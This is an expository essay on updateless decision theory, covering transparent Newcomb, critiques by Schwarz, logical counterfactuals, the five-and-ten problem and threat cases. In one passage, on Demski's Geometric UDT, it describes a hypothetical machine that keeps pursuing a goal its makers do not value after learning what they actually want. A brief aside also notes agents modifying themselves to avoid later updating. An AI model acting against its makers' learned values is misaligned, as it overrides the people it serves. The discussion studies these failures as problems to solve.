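An updateless agent departs from causal decision theory in two ways. She chooses a decision rule instead of a decision, and she stops conditioning on what she has observed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these steps by adding a "mechanism" variable for each ordinary variable in a causal graph. The mechanism sets the probabilities of its variable's values, given that variable's causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, the rule affects the decision directly and the prediction through the predictor's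 mechanism, but no arrow runs from the decision to the prediction.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows what each step does. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put it there if and only if he predicted that she would one-box on seeing it. He predicts her response to seeing the million because, if he predicted only what she would actually do, an agent who one-boxed only when the million was missing would prove him wrong every time. Meacham deals with this difficulty by barring such policies.

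| Policy | Result if the million is there | Result if it is missing | Chance it is there | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box if it is there, two-box if missing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 99% | $990,010 |
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | 99% | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $11,000 |
| Two-box if it is there, one-box if missing | $1,001,000 | $0 | 1% | $10,010 |

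A causal decision theorist who sees the million calculates E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs], the expected utility of setting her decision to d, given what she has observed. She compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,001,000 for taking both, so she takes both. If she chooses a decision rule instead but still conditions on seeing the million, she compares the same two sums and still takes both, because the observation has already fixed what is in the box.

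If she stops conditioning on the observation but still chooses an act, she assigns some probability p to the million being there. Intervening on her act cuts its link to her decision rule, so p stays the same whatever she does. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. She leaves the $1,000 behind only if she stops conditioning and also chooses a policy instead of an act. She then calculates E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)] and compares $990,010 with $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection", since an agent who selects a policy while conditioning on her observations gains nothing here.

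Everitt and colleagues extended causal and evidential decision theory to agents who act and observe repeatedly. In their model, a hidden state of the world may influence both what the agent does and what she observes. In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, so an evidential decision theorist avoids petting a kitten because doing so would be evidence that she is infected. When she has several actions ahead, she could treat either her next action or her whole future policy as evidence about the hidden state. The two methods can give different answers, so evidential theory has two natural extensions. Causal theory has only one, because a causal agent never treats her own choices as evidence about the hidden state. Under all three extensions, the agent evaluates what will follow the history she has already observed, so even the one who considers her whole policy is updateful.

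MacDermott and colleagues combine updateful and updateless reasoning with each of the three kinds of dependence, which gives six theories. The transparent problem in the table is the version in which the agent can see the million.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
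| Updateful functional | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Functional | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

All three updateless theories lead an agent to one-box when she sees the million, so logical dependence isn't needed to explain that choice. It matters in the case of the twin, because an updateless causal agent treats the twin's policy as separate from her own. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai meant UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to class it with functional decision theory because the two seem to share the same intended notion of dependence. They add that updateless evidential theory would probably serve in place of the functional version. It needs no theory of logical causes, and it seems to differ from the functional version only on problems that philosophers suspect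 are badly defined.

### Can the best disposition require an irrational act?

Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagined an armed robber who threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him so irrational that threats have no effect on him, and the robber can do nothing but flee. Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational but that the man's acts under its influence were still irrational. Barnett replies that these acts are rational too, because they belong to the best policy available.

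Schwarz takes Parfit's side of this question in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections. He argues that someone who faces a blackmailer can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, and that someone who sees $1,000,000 in a box can no longer affect whether it is there. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from neutral premises, so he examines the claim that functional decision theorists do better, which might have settled the matter.

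Suppose 2,000 people play the transparent game. Half of them one-box when they see the million, and the other half always two-box. If the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group, 990 of the one-boxers see the million and take it, while the other ten find it missing and leave with $1,000 each, for a total of $990,010,000. Ten of the two-boxers get $1,001,000 each and 990 get $1,000 each, for a total of $11,000,000. But among those who see the million, each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer. Schwarz prefers to compare people in the same situation, however they got there, while Yudkowsky and Soares count how a policy affects which situation a person faces.

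The policy of one-boxing does better than always two-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%, the same threshold as for Parfit's hitchhiker. Seeing the million is like reaching town, in that an agent with the right policy usually gets that far and then has to give up $1,000 she could have kept.

The causal decision theorist James Joyce replies that a two-boxer can wish she had the options that one-boxers get without regretting her choice. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post about this dispute, quotes an answer to him. Rachel, who took both boxes, envies Irene, who took one. Rachel might reasonably envy Irene's genes if the predictor had rewarded those, but he rewards anyone who makes Irene's choice, for whatever reason, and Rachel could have made it. This answer works well against Joyce in the original problem, where both women face the same closed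 box. In the transparent version, Rachel usually sees that the million is missing, and by then making Irene's choice would only lose her $1,000.

Schwarz grants that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better, on average across a population, than selfish agents who follow causal decision theory. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, has the theories compete in a simulation and reports that functional decision theory performs well. Such results depend on which problems the population meets. Schwarz imagines a world in which somebody punishes users of functional decision theory and gives causal decision theorists better options. A commenter on his post answered that no decision theory can protect its users from punishment for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair and claim an advantage only in problems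 where the outcome depends solely on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. Schwarz replies that this standard favours their theory from the start, since causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair in the same way.

Schwarz also describes a case in which functional decision theory seems to harm the people who follow it. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory, so if the theory recommended against having children, he might never have been born. Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a miserable life at 40 and never existing at 0, and that if the theory recommended against children, he would have a probability s of never existing. Under the theory, he compares 40 for having children with an expected 100(1 − s) for not having them, and has children if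 s is above 0.6. This leaves him 60 worse off, because his choice has no effect on his own birth. A commenter objected that if each generation were certain to match the last, the chain of fathers could never have begun. Schwarz answered that he had meant a match that was only probable, for which the problem remains.

An agent can avoid this result by choosing only her own policy. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose that a mathematical function has a different output, when she could suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act, which is at least possible. Barnett's theory works this way. The man would choose his own policy, which did not cause his father's, and would remain childless. But if he and his father had copied their decision procedure from the same book, Barnett's rule about the earliest physical policy would link their choices again.

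Schwarz has another explanation of why dispositions to cooperate seem sensible. A designer could keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cares as much about the other's payoff as about her own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to her, mutual defection is worth 2, and an outcome where only one player cooperates is worth 3, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. This explains cooperation between twins without appealing to predictors. An agent with these values would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

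### Whether the two sides disagree

One way to resolve the dispute is to treat the two sides as answering different questions. Causal and evidential decision theorists ask which act is best for someone in a given situation, while updateless theorists ask which policy is best for someone who might end up in it. William MacAskill, another philosopher critical of functional decision theory, takes a similar view. On his approach, causal decision theory can assess acts, rules and dispositions separately, so the best disposition may sometimes produce an act that isn't the best one. On this view, the one-boxer has the better policy, but she should still take the extra $1,000.

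Some defenders of UDT reject this truce. They argue that a decision problem must include both a situation and an account of how an agent with a given decision procedure would come to be in it. One can then insert different procedures and compare how they perform. In the transparent game, the predictor consults the agent's procedure to find out what she would do if she saw the million, and fills the box accordingly. Comparing a one-boxer with a two-boxer when both can see the million leaves out this step, which is the reason 99% of one-boxers and only 1% of two-boxers get to see the million.

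How far this argument goes depends on what counts as a fair test. Under a strict requirement, an agent's beliefs must be accurate whenever anyone consults her procedure, even when the predictor only imagines her. An imagined agent who sees the million must then allow that she may be imaginary. She therefore has a reason to one-box without ignoring anything she has observed, because her choice may determine whether the real box gets the money. Under a looser requirement, the predictor can ask what she would do if she were certain that she saw real money. UDT has a clear advantage only if a fair test can include such questions. Someone who wants advice for her actual situation can still decline to judge herself by her average performance.

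The defenders also argue from what makes someone a single agent. Before the prediction, an agent who expects always to two-box would pay up to $979,010 to bind herself to one-box when she sees the million, because doing so raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010. Once she sees the million, she would pay up to $1,000 to be released. Her earlier and later selves would each spend money to defeat the other, even though what she wants has not changed. The argument is weaker if learning which world is real changes what she cares about, as it may for someone who has just lost Omega's coin toss.

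### Keeping faith with a past self

MacAskill devised a case in which the better policy can kill the agent. She must choose between a right-hand box, which is safe but costs $100, and a left-hand box, which is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there if and only if he expected her to choose the right-hand box on seeing it, and he makes one mistake in 10^24 predictions. A policy of taking the right-hand box costs her $100. If she values her life at $10 million, a policy of taking the left-hand box has an expected cost of 10^7 × 10^−24, or 10^−17 dollars. An updateless agent therefore takes the left-hand box, even when she can see the bomb. She would pay the $100 only if she valued her life at more than 10^26 dollars.

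For some people this is enough to refute the theory. Others keep the policy but give up the claim that taking the left-hand box is a rational act. On their account, the agent should resolve once to do whatever it would have been good to commit herself to. When she later takes the box with the bomb, she is honoring a bet that was excellent when she accepted it but happened to lose. This account leads to the same acts as an updateless theory, and it is compatible with Schwarz's view of what is rational for someone who can see a bomb.

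But the agent still needs a reason to make such a broad commitment, and causal decision theory gives her only part of one. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal agent who knows that somebody will copy her and make her play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, she will make herself a cooperator, because her copy will inherit the change and she will get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If she misses that chance, she will refuse to change afterwards, because changing would no longer affect what the copy does.

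Predictors raise the same difficulty, as they did in counterfactual mugging. A person who makes her resolution today has no causal reason to extend it to a predictor who died last year. Advocates of the commitment reply that nobody has modelled a human closely enough for the difference to matter in practice. Within the thought experiment, however, she can extend the promise to old predictions only if she values what the policy would have achieved before she made any promise, which is the updateless judgement that the appeal to loyalty was supposed to replace.

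## What the definition leaves open: logical counterfactuals and the prior

To rank policies, the UDT1.1 formula requires a prior and a function M, which gives the probability of each set of histories under each policy. Counterfactual mugging supplies both by stipulating a fair coin and a reliable predictor. Without such stipulations, an agent has to work out what would happen under policies she will never adopt and which of her beliefs count as prior.

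### Outputs that an algorithm never gives

A deterministic program returns exactly one output for each input. If Dai's algorithm S returns "pay" on some input, the statement "S returns 'refuse' on that input" is logically false, like "7 is an even number". M still has to assign probabilities to what would follow if it were true. Claims about what would follow from a logically false statement are called logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, note that some of them are easy to understand. If mathematicians discovered that P = NP, meaning roughly that any problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, much of the Internet's encryption would fail. That claim would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. But in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so after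 such a proof it would be equally correct to say that if P = NP, encryption would be safe.

Conditional probability has a similar problem. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A). An agent who can work out from her own source code that she will not take an action gives that action a probability of zero, so its expected utility is 0/0.

One response is to draw a graph of logical as well as causal dependence, as functional decision theorists do. Soares and Fallenstein found no general way to draw it. The agent would have to recognise her own algorithm even if it were disguised or rewritten in another programming language. She would also need a rule for how a change in her output affects programs that only resemble hers, such as an opponent's imperfect model of her.

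Another response is to have the agent search for proofs of statements of the form "if my algorithm returns a, the outcome is o" and take the action with the best outcome she can prove. Nobody has to specify where she appears in the world-program, because a proof about the program must cover the effects of her output wherever they occur. LessWrong's *Ambient decision theory* describes a variant of UDT along these lines, with first-order logic in place of Dai's mathematical intuition.

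### The five-and-ten problem

A search for proofs can go wrong even in a very simple choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent who may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The world is a program, U, that returns 10 if the agent's program, A, returns 10, and returns 5 if A returns 5. A has access to the source code of both programs and works as follows:

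1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the procedure looks like a cautious way to get $10. The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system of the kind the agent uses can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

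Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it and returns 5, since 5 is greater than 0. U then returns 5 too, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because A does not return 10 and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

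Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical error, but "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" is true only because the agent takes the $5. Searching for longer only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

### Attempts at a repair

The agent could look at short proofs first. This gets her $10 here because the genuine proofs are very short. But if somebody rewrites U to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proofs get longer and the spurious one hardly does, so she finds the spurious one first.

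A better repair changes the order of the search. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of UDT, the agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome. If she finds none, she tries the next best outcome, and so on. In the five-and-ten problem, she starts with $10. Suppose she first looks for a proof that taking the $5 bill would give her $10. Since the bill is worth only $5, such a proof would also show that she does not take it. But she would take the bill if she found the proof, and a consistent system cannot prove both that she takes it and that she doesn't, so no such proof exists. She then looks for a proof that taking the $10 bill would give her $10, finds one, and takes that bill. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that an agent of this kind always gets the best outcome she can prove to be attainable.

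The repair has three limitations. The agent has to know when no proof exists, which no program can determine in general. Her proofs also give only certainties, whereas M has to supply probabilities. Finally, the argument for the repair covers only her reasoning about herself, not about other programs. Suppose she considers a program that always returns Low, in a world where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. She can prove that the program does not return Med, which implies that if it returned Med, the outcome would be 3. If she checks Med before High, she will conclude that Med is the program's best option.

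Uncertainty about one's own actions avoids dividing by zero but does not guarantee sensible answers. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent who almost always turns left. She thinks she would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits, and that the damage would cause other disasters. If she turns left for that reason, her reasoning is bad even though her probabilities are well defined.

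An agent can also use epsilon-exploration, which means occasionally trying each action, at moments she cannot predict, to learn what happens. This works well for choosing between banknotes, but an unpredictable act can have a different result from a settled disposition. For example, suppose an applicant for a job as a security guard has an interviewer who can read her source code. She might profit from a single random theft, since the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but a disposition to steal would keep her from being hired. UDT compares dispositions, so an updateless agent can draw the wrong conclusion from this kind of exploration.

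Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the right answer seems obvious only from outside the problem. Whoever writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, so they can try different agents in its place. An agent inside the problem sees only one world, which includes herself. Demski and Garrabrant think the puzzle remains, because people somehow manage to take the $10.

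### A digit of pi in place of a coin

Even an agent who reasons correctly about her own output can lose by knowing too much. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars as they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict his choice, so he writes 9. She does predict it, and her best response is to write 1. If she had settled on a number before simulating him, he could not have gained this advantage. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they learn what others will do, which can lead to a commitment race.

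The agent in this game learns something by calculating, not by observing. People are often uncertain about facts they could in principle work out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. Someone who has not calculated it may reasonably give each of the ten possibilities the same probability, even though nine of them are impossible.

Nesov, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaced Omega's coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent who would have paid had it been even. Before the agent calculates the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as with the coin. Once she has calculated that it is even, the world in which she wins is logically impossible, not just unreal. If UDT requires her to ignore calculations as well as observations,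 she must still assign that world a value.

The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that consistency seems to require updateless logical probabilities. An agent willing to bet on digits of pi would need a fixed "logical prior", and would go on paying even when the digit seemed as obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4. One commenter objected that the problem may not be well defined. Suppose the agent checks the digit herself before Omega asks for money, and it is odd. Omega then needs to know what she would have done if she had found it to be even, but a correct check could not have given that result. If she does not check, the problem makes sense, because Omega can lie to her about the digit.

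It is also unclear what a logical prior would look like. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a meeting held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers giving each mathematical theory a score equal to the probability that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency. A theory in which the digit is odd, though inconsistent, could pass almost every test and so score highly. But Omega also has to know what the agent would do if the digit were different, which brings back the problem of defining M.

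### Choosing a policy early

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposed a partial solution that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. The probabilities behave like prices in a market for tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true. No trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited sum. At any moment the inductor may be wrong about many digits of pi, but its errors do not follow a pattern that such a trader could exploit forever.

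Let n be the time available for the whole calculation and f(n) a much shorter time. Demski's agent decides as follows:

1. Run the inductor for the short time f(n) to get an early set of probabilities, P_f(n).
2. Consider a set of policies, each of which is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action.
3. Use P_f(n) to estimate the expected utility of each policy, and choose the policy with the highest.
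4. Run the inductor for the full time n to get P_n, feed these probabilities to the chosen policy, and take the action it returns.

The later probabilities have the same role as observations in ordinary UDT. Suppose the digit in Nesov's problem is too hard to calculate in the short run but easy in the long run. The early inductor gives each case a probability of 1/2, so the agent chooses a policy of paying regardless of the later result, and she still pays when the digit turns out to be even. The early probabilities don't have to be equal, because if the early inductor gives an odd digit a probability of p, the policy has an expected value of 10,000p − 100(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above about 1%.

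The agent also tries out policies at times the early inductor cannot predict, so she learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. She does well in a version of Newcomb's problem where she has more computing power than the predictor and can calculate what he put in the box. If she chooses her policy early enough for him to work it out, she chooses to one-box, and he fills the box.

Demski called the method a "dirty trick". It works only if f is chosen so that the early inductor is already sensible but has not yet learned the facts that the agent needs to ignore. Making f grow more slowly lets the agent pay on easier digits, but she then takes longer to reach reasonable policies and has to take stranger possibilities seriously. Demski gave no principle for choosing f. One commenter suggested using an even earlier run of the inductor to decide how to use the early one, but someone would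 still have to decide how early that run should be. Another said that an agent who ignores too much may give up control to beings that do not exist, and one who ignores too little will miss chances to cooperate.

In a problem called Troll Bridge, the method seems to fail for any f that keeps growing. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it to explore, but otherwise lets her cross safely. If she could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, she would cross only when exploring, so crossing would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, she can therefore prove that it does, and from then on she avoids a bridge she could have crossed safely when not exploring. A slower f only delays when she finds the proof. Demski was fairly sure of this result but had not checked its proof in detail. He also admitted that the agent cannot keep reconsidering her policy, because she is bound by the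 one she chose early on.

### Possibilities that the prior left out

*Embedded Agency* describes a card game that an updateless agent plays well. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. He then states his probability p that it is high, and she loses p² dollars. If she shows her low cards, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice who sees a low card keeps it hidden, because her earlier self would have committed her to doing so.

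This advice makes sense only if her earlier self could have foreseen the game. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT requires an earlier self who can foresee every situation the agent may meet. An earlier self whose Bayesian prior contains every possibility could do this. But a real agent is smaller than the world she lives in and will sometimes think of possibilities she had not considered before, so her earlier self does not know enough to make all her decisions.

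Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, suggest letting the agent revise her prior when this happens. In their example, Alice plays Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. The other driver predicts her policy perfectly. If he expects her to keep going whatever he does, he swerves. Alice then discovers that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If p is her prior probability of meeting one, her options are worth the following:

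| Alice's policy if the other driver keeps going | Normal driver | Crazy driver | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the possibility of a crazy driver occurs to Alice only when she sees the other driver keep going. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her original plan and keeps going too. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had at the start, given what she can now conceive of, and adopts the policy that is best by that prior. She adds the new possibility to her prior but does not condition on what she saw. If she settles on p = 1/2, keeping going is worth −5, so she swerves. If she settles on p = 1/20, it is worth −0.5, so she keeps going, whereas an updateful agent would swerve after seeing the other driver refuse to.

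A normal driver can exploit this. If he foresees that refusing to swerve will make Alice think of crazy drivers and give way, he will refuse. She will then get −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by her revised prior. When the two conflict, they favor following that policy.

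They leave open how she should choose the revised prior. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, so an agent who thought rain twice as likely as snow should still think so after hail occurs to her. Critics reply that becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, writes that epistemologists have no satisfactory account of how to change one's probabilities in such cases.

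### When an updateless agent fails to learn

A prior that contains everything causes a different problem. In Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega returns every week to ask the agent for another $100 over the same lost coin toss. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 for every week she would have paid. By her prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, so an updateless agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks she has lost $10,000, though she has known since the first week that the coin did not come up heads.

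She may also fail to pay when she should. Demski imagines a prior that gives a probability of 1/2 to Lizard World, where lizards reward any agent whose policy is to behave updatefully. If the reward is R dollars, a policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth half of $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth half of R, so she refuses if R is above 4,950. Seeing that she is on Earth does not change this, because she still gives weight to Lizard World. Even if Lizard World has a probability of only one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion is enough to make her refuse. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she lives in, but a broad prior will include many worlds like Lizard World.

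Demski considered requiring the agent to eventually update on each fact she learns. She could then pay Omega for a while, but would stop in the end. He did not fully endorse this rule, and he discussed the objection that an agent who expects to update later has a reason to modify herself so that she won't. He replied that an agent's prior gives her good reasons only if the prior is good, and that people were still working out which prior to use. He added that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would want to remain updateless. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

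In Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), the agent settles the matter by a kind of bargaining. A machine assigns equal probability to its makers valuing rainbows and to their valuing puppies, and it will soon learn which is true. Rainbows in either possible world are worth 100 to makers who value rainbows, and puppies in either world are worth 90 to makers who value puppies. If the makers care about what the machine does in both worlds, always making rainbows has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 = 100, while giving each world what its makers value has an expected value of only 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. An updateless machine that maximizes expected value therefore makes rainbows even after learning that its makers value puppies.

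Demski's machine starts instead from what an updateful machine would achieve, which is 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true. It then picks the policy that maximises the product of the gains over these figures. Here no policy does better on one hypothesis without doing worse on the other, so the machine keeps to the updateful policy and the puppy lovers get puppies. One commenter thought that making rainbows was the right answer for makers who cared about both worlds equally. The method also fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, because any gain for one is a loss for the other and the product can never rise above zero. Bargaining doesn't directly justify paying Omega either, since the agent gets nothing in return in the branch where it pays.

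### Updating without forgetting the other branches

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian decision theory handles an incomplete prior differently. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across the set. The set can describe the parts of the world the agent understands and leave the rest open, so the agent doesn't need a hypothesis that is right in every detail.

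When she observes something, she stops modelling the branches it rules out, but she adds a constant for the utility she expects in them under her policy. In counterfactual mugging with a single distribution, she still gives the tails branch its original weight of 1/2 after losing the toss, so paying there lowers her expected utility by 50. A policy of paying also adds a constant of 5,000 from the heads branch, while a policy of refusing adds nothing. She compares 4,950 with 0 and pays. She has updated on the coin and still carried out the plan that was best beforehand. But the constant depends on what would have happened in the branch she ruled out, so she still needs an answer to the question that M was supposed to settle.

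### Dai's later assessment

Dai once saw UDT as a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and cooperation with a twin. But Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists seven major problems, most of which he considers wide open, and writes that he is not sure UDT is even on the right track. The problems include how to define logical counterfactuals and how to ignore logical facts when agents are racing to commit themselves. He also points out that UDT assumes an agent has her own source code and can reason about it mathematically, which humans cannot do. People also seem to care especially about themselves, but a UDT utility function ranks whole histories of the world without identifying anyone in them as "me".

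In another of Dai's problems, most agents in a population are updateless, but a few are causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. Agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. With the payoffs used earlier and one causal decision theorist in every ten agents, an updateless agent who cooperates expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while a causal decision theorist who defects expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. One commenter found this unremarkable, since people always benefit from being trusted by those they can safely cheat. Dai answered that the causal decision theorist then has no reason to become updateless, which makes it hard to call UDT an advance.

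Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian work had made progress on all seven problems and had tended to confirm the intuition behind UDT, but not any of the early attempts to formalise it. She considered the choice of prior subjective, and argued that no single prior does best in every universe. Dai said he would find a subjective answer unsatisfying, and that an approach at such an early stage could easily get stuck on a hard problem.

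In a 2025 comment, Dai wrote that he was very confused about how to apply theories like UDT in practice, and that he mostly relied on other views, including common-sense ethics and standard game theory based on causal decision theory. His best guess was that different people's decisions have very little logical correlation with each other, so for humans such theories come close to causal decision theory. He suspected that a person's typical decision is logically correlated only with the decisions of their copies in other possible universes.

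## Threats: when a policy of refusal pays

Somebody who makes threats for profit has no reason to threaten a person he expects to refuse. UDT accounts for this because it compares policies by all the consequences of holding them, including whether anyone makes a threat. An agent who starts reasoning only when the threat arrives leaves out the policy's effect on whether the threat is made.

### Blackmail that depends on the victim's policy

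In a case Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly gets hold of its source code. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he deploys the virus, it stays inactive for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop it. Since he would lose as much as the agent, he will deploy it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

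Once the virus is in place, a causal decision theorist pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he deploys the virus. He doesn't deploy it against an agent with a policy of refusing, so that agent loses nothing. If a causal agent considered the threat before the researcher obtained its code, it would recognise the advantage of this policy and pay for a chance to bind itself to refuse. An updateless agent refuses even if it hasn't bound itself beforehand.

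Choosing a policy does not always protect an agent from blackmail. In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher predicts what the agent will do from a copy of its original code. The agent can rewrite itself after he takes the copy but before he decides whether to deploy the virus. A causal agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse, because nothing it does now can affect what the copy does. If it is certain that the copy would leave itself unchanged, it expects to face the virus either way, and a rewrite would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the causal agent would pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. They add that even an updateless agent pays the researcher here if it considers only causal effects. To avoid paying, the agent has to treat the copy's choice as logically linked to its own.

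Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher's predictions are imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a program that will publish a secret unless the victim sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. Suppose he mistakes 0.09% of refusers for people who would pay. A policy of paying costs the victim $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs her an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900. She therefore refuses, even when the program is already running and she knows that he has made a mistake. If he made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, she would do better to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which she pays, but this looks like a typo for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 at 0.011%.

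In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain she will never be in such a situation again, so refusing cannot protect her in future. Schwarz says she would be insane not to pay.

An updateless agent often agrees with Schwarz that she should pay. If paying costs $1 and ruin would cost her $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If he is less accurate than that, she pays. But Schwarz's objection still applies when the blackmailer is accurate enough to make refusing the better policy, because the blackmailer's rare mistakes will ruin people who could have saved themselves for $1. Anyone who treats theories like updateless decision theory as advice about commitments, as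 *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* does, can accept this and still defend the policy of refusing.

### XOR blackmail: a letter that is evidence

XOR blackmail resembles these cases, but the sender makes no threat. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then writes to her that he has sent the letter only because either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and will not pay. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

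Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. The homeowner's policy determines when she receives one.

| Policy on receiving the letter | If there are termites | If there are no termites | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $1,000,000 × p |

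Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − p), so an updateless agent refuses. An evidential decision theorist pays, because she reasons that, given the letter, she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. Defenders of evidential theory often reply to such examples that an agent with enough self-knowledge will not be misled, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that here she pays even with perfect self-knowledge. In the original version, from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor asks for $100 million. A policy of paying costs an average of $99.6 million and does not make the scandal less likely.

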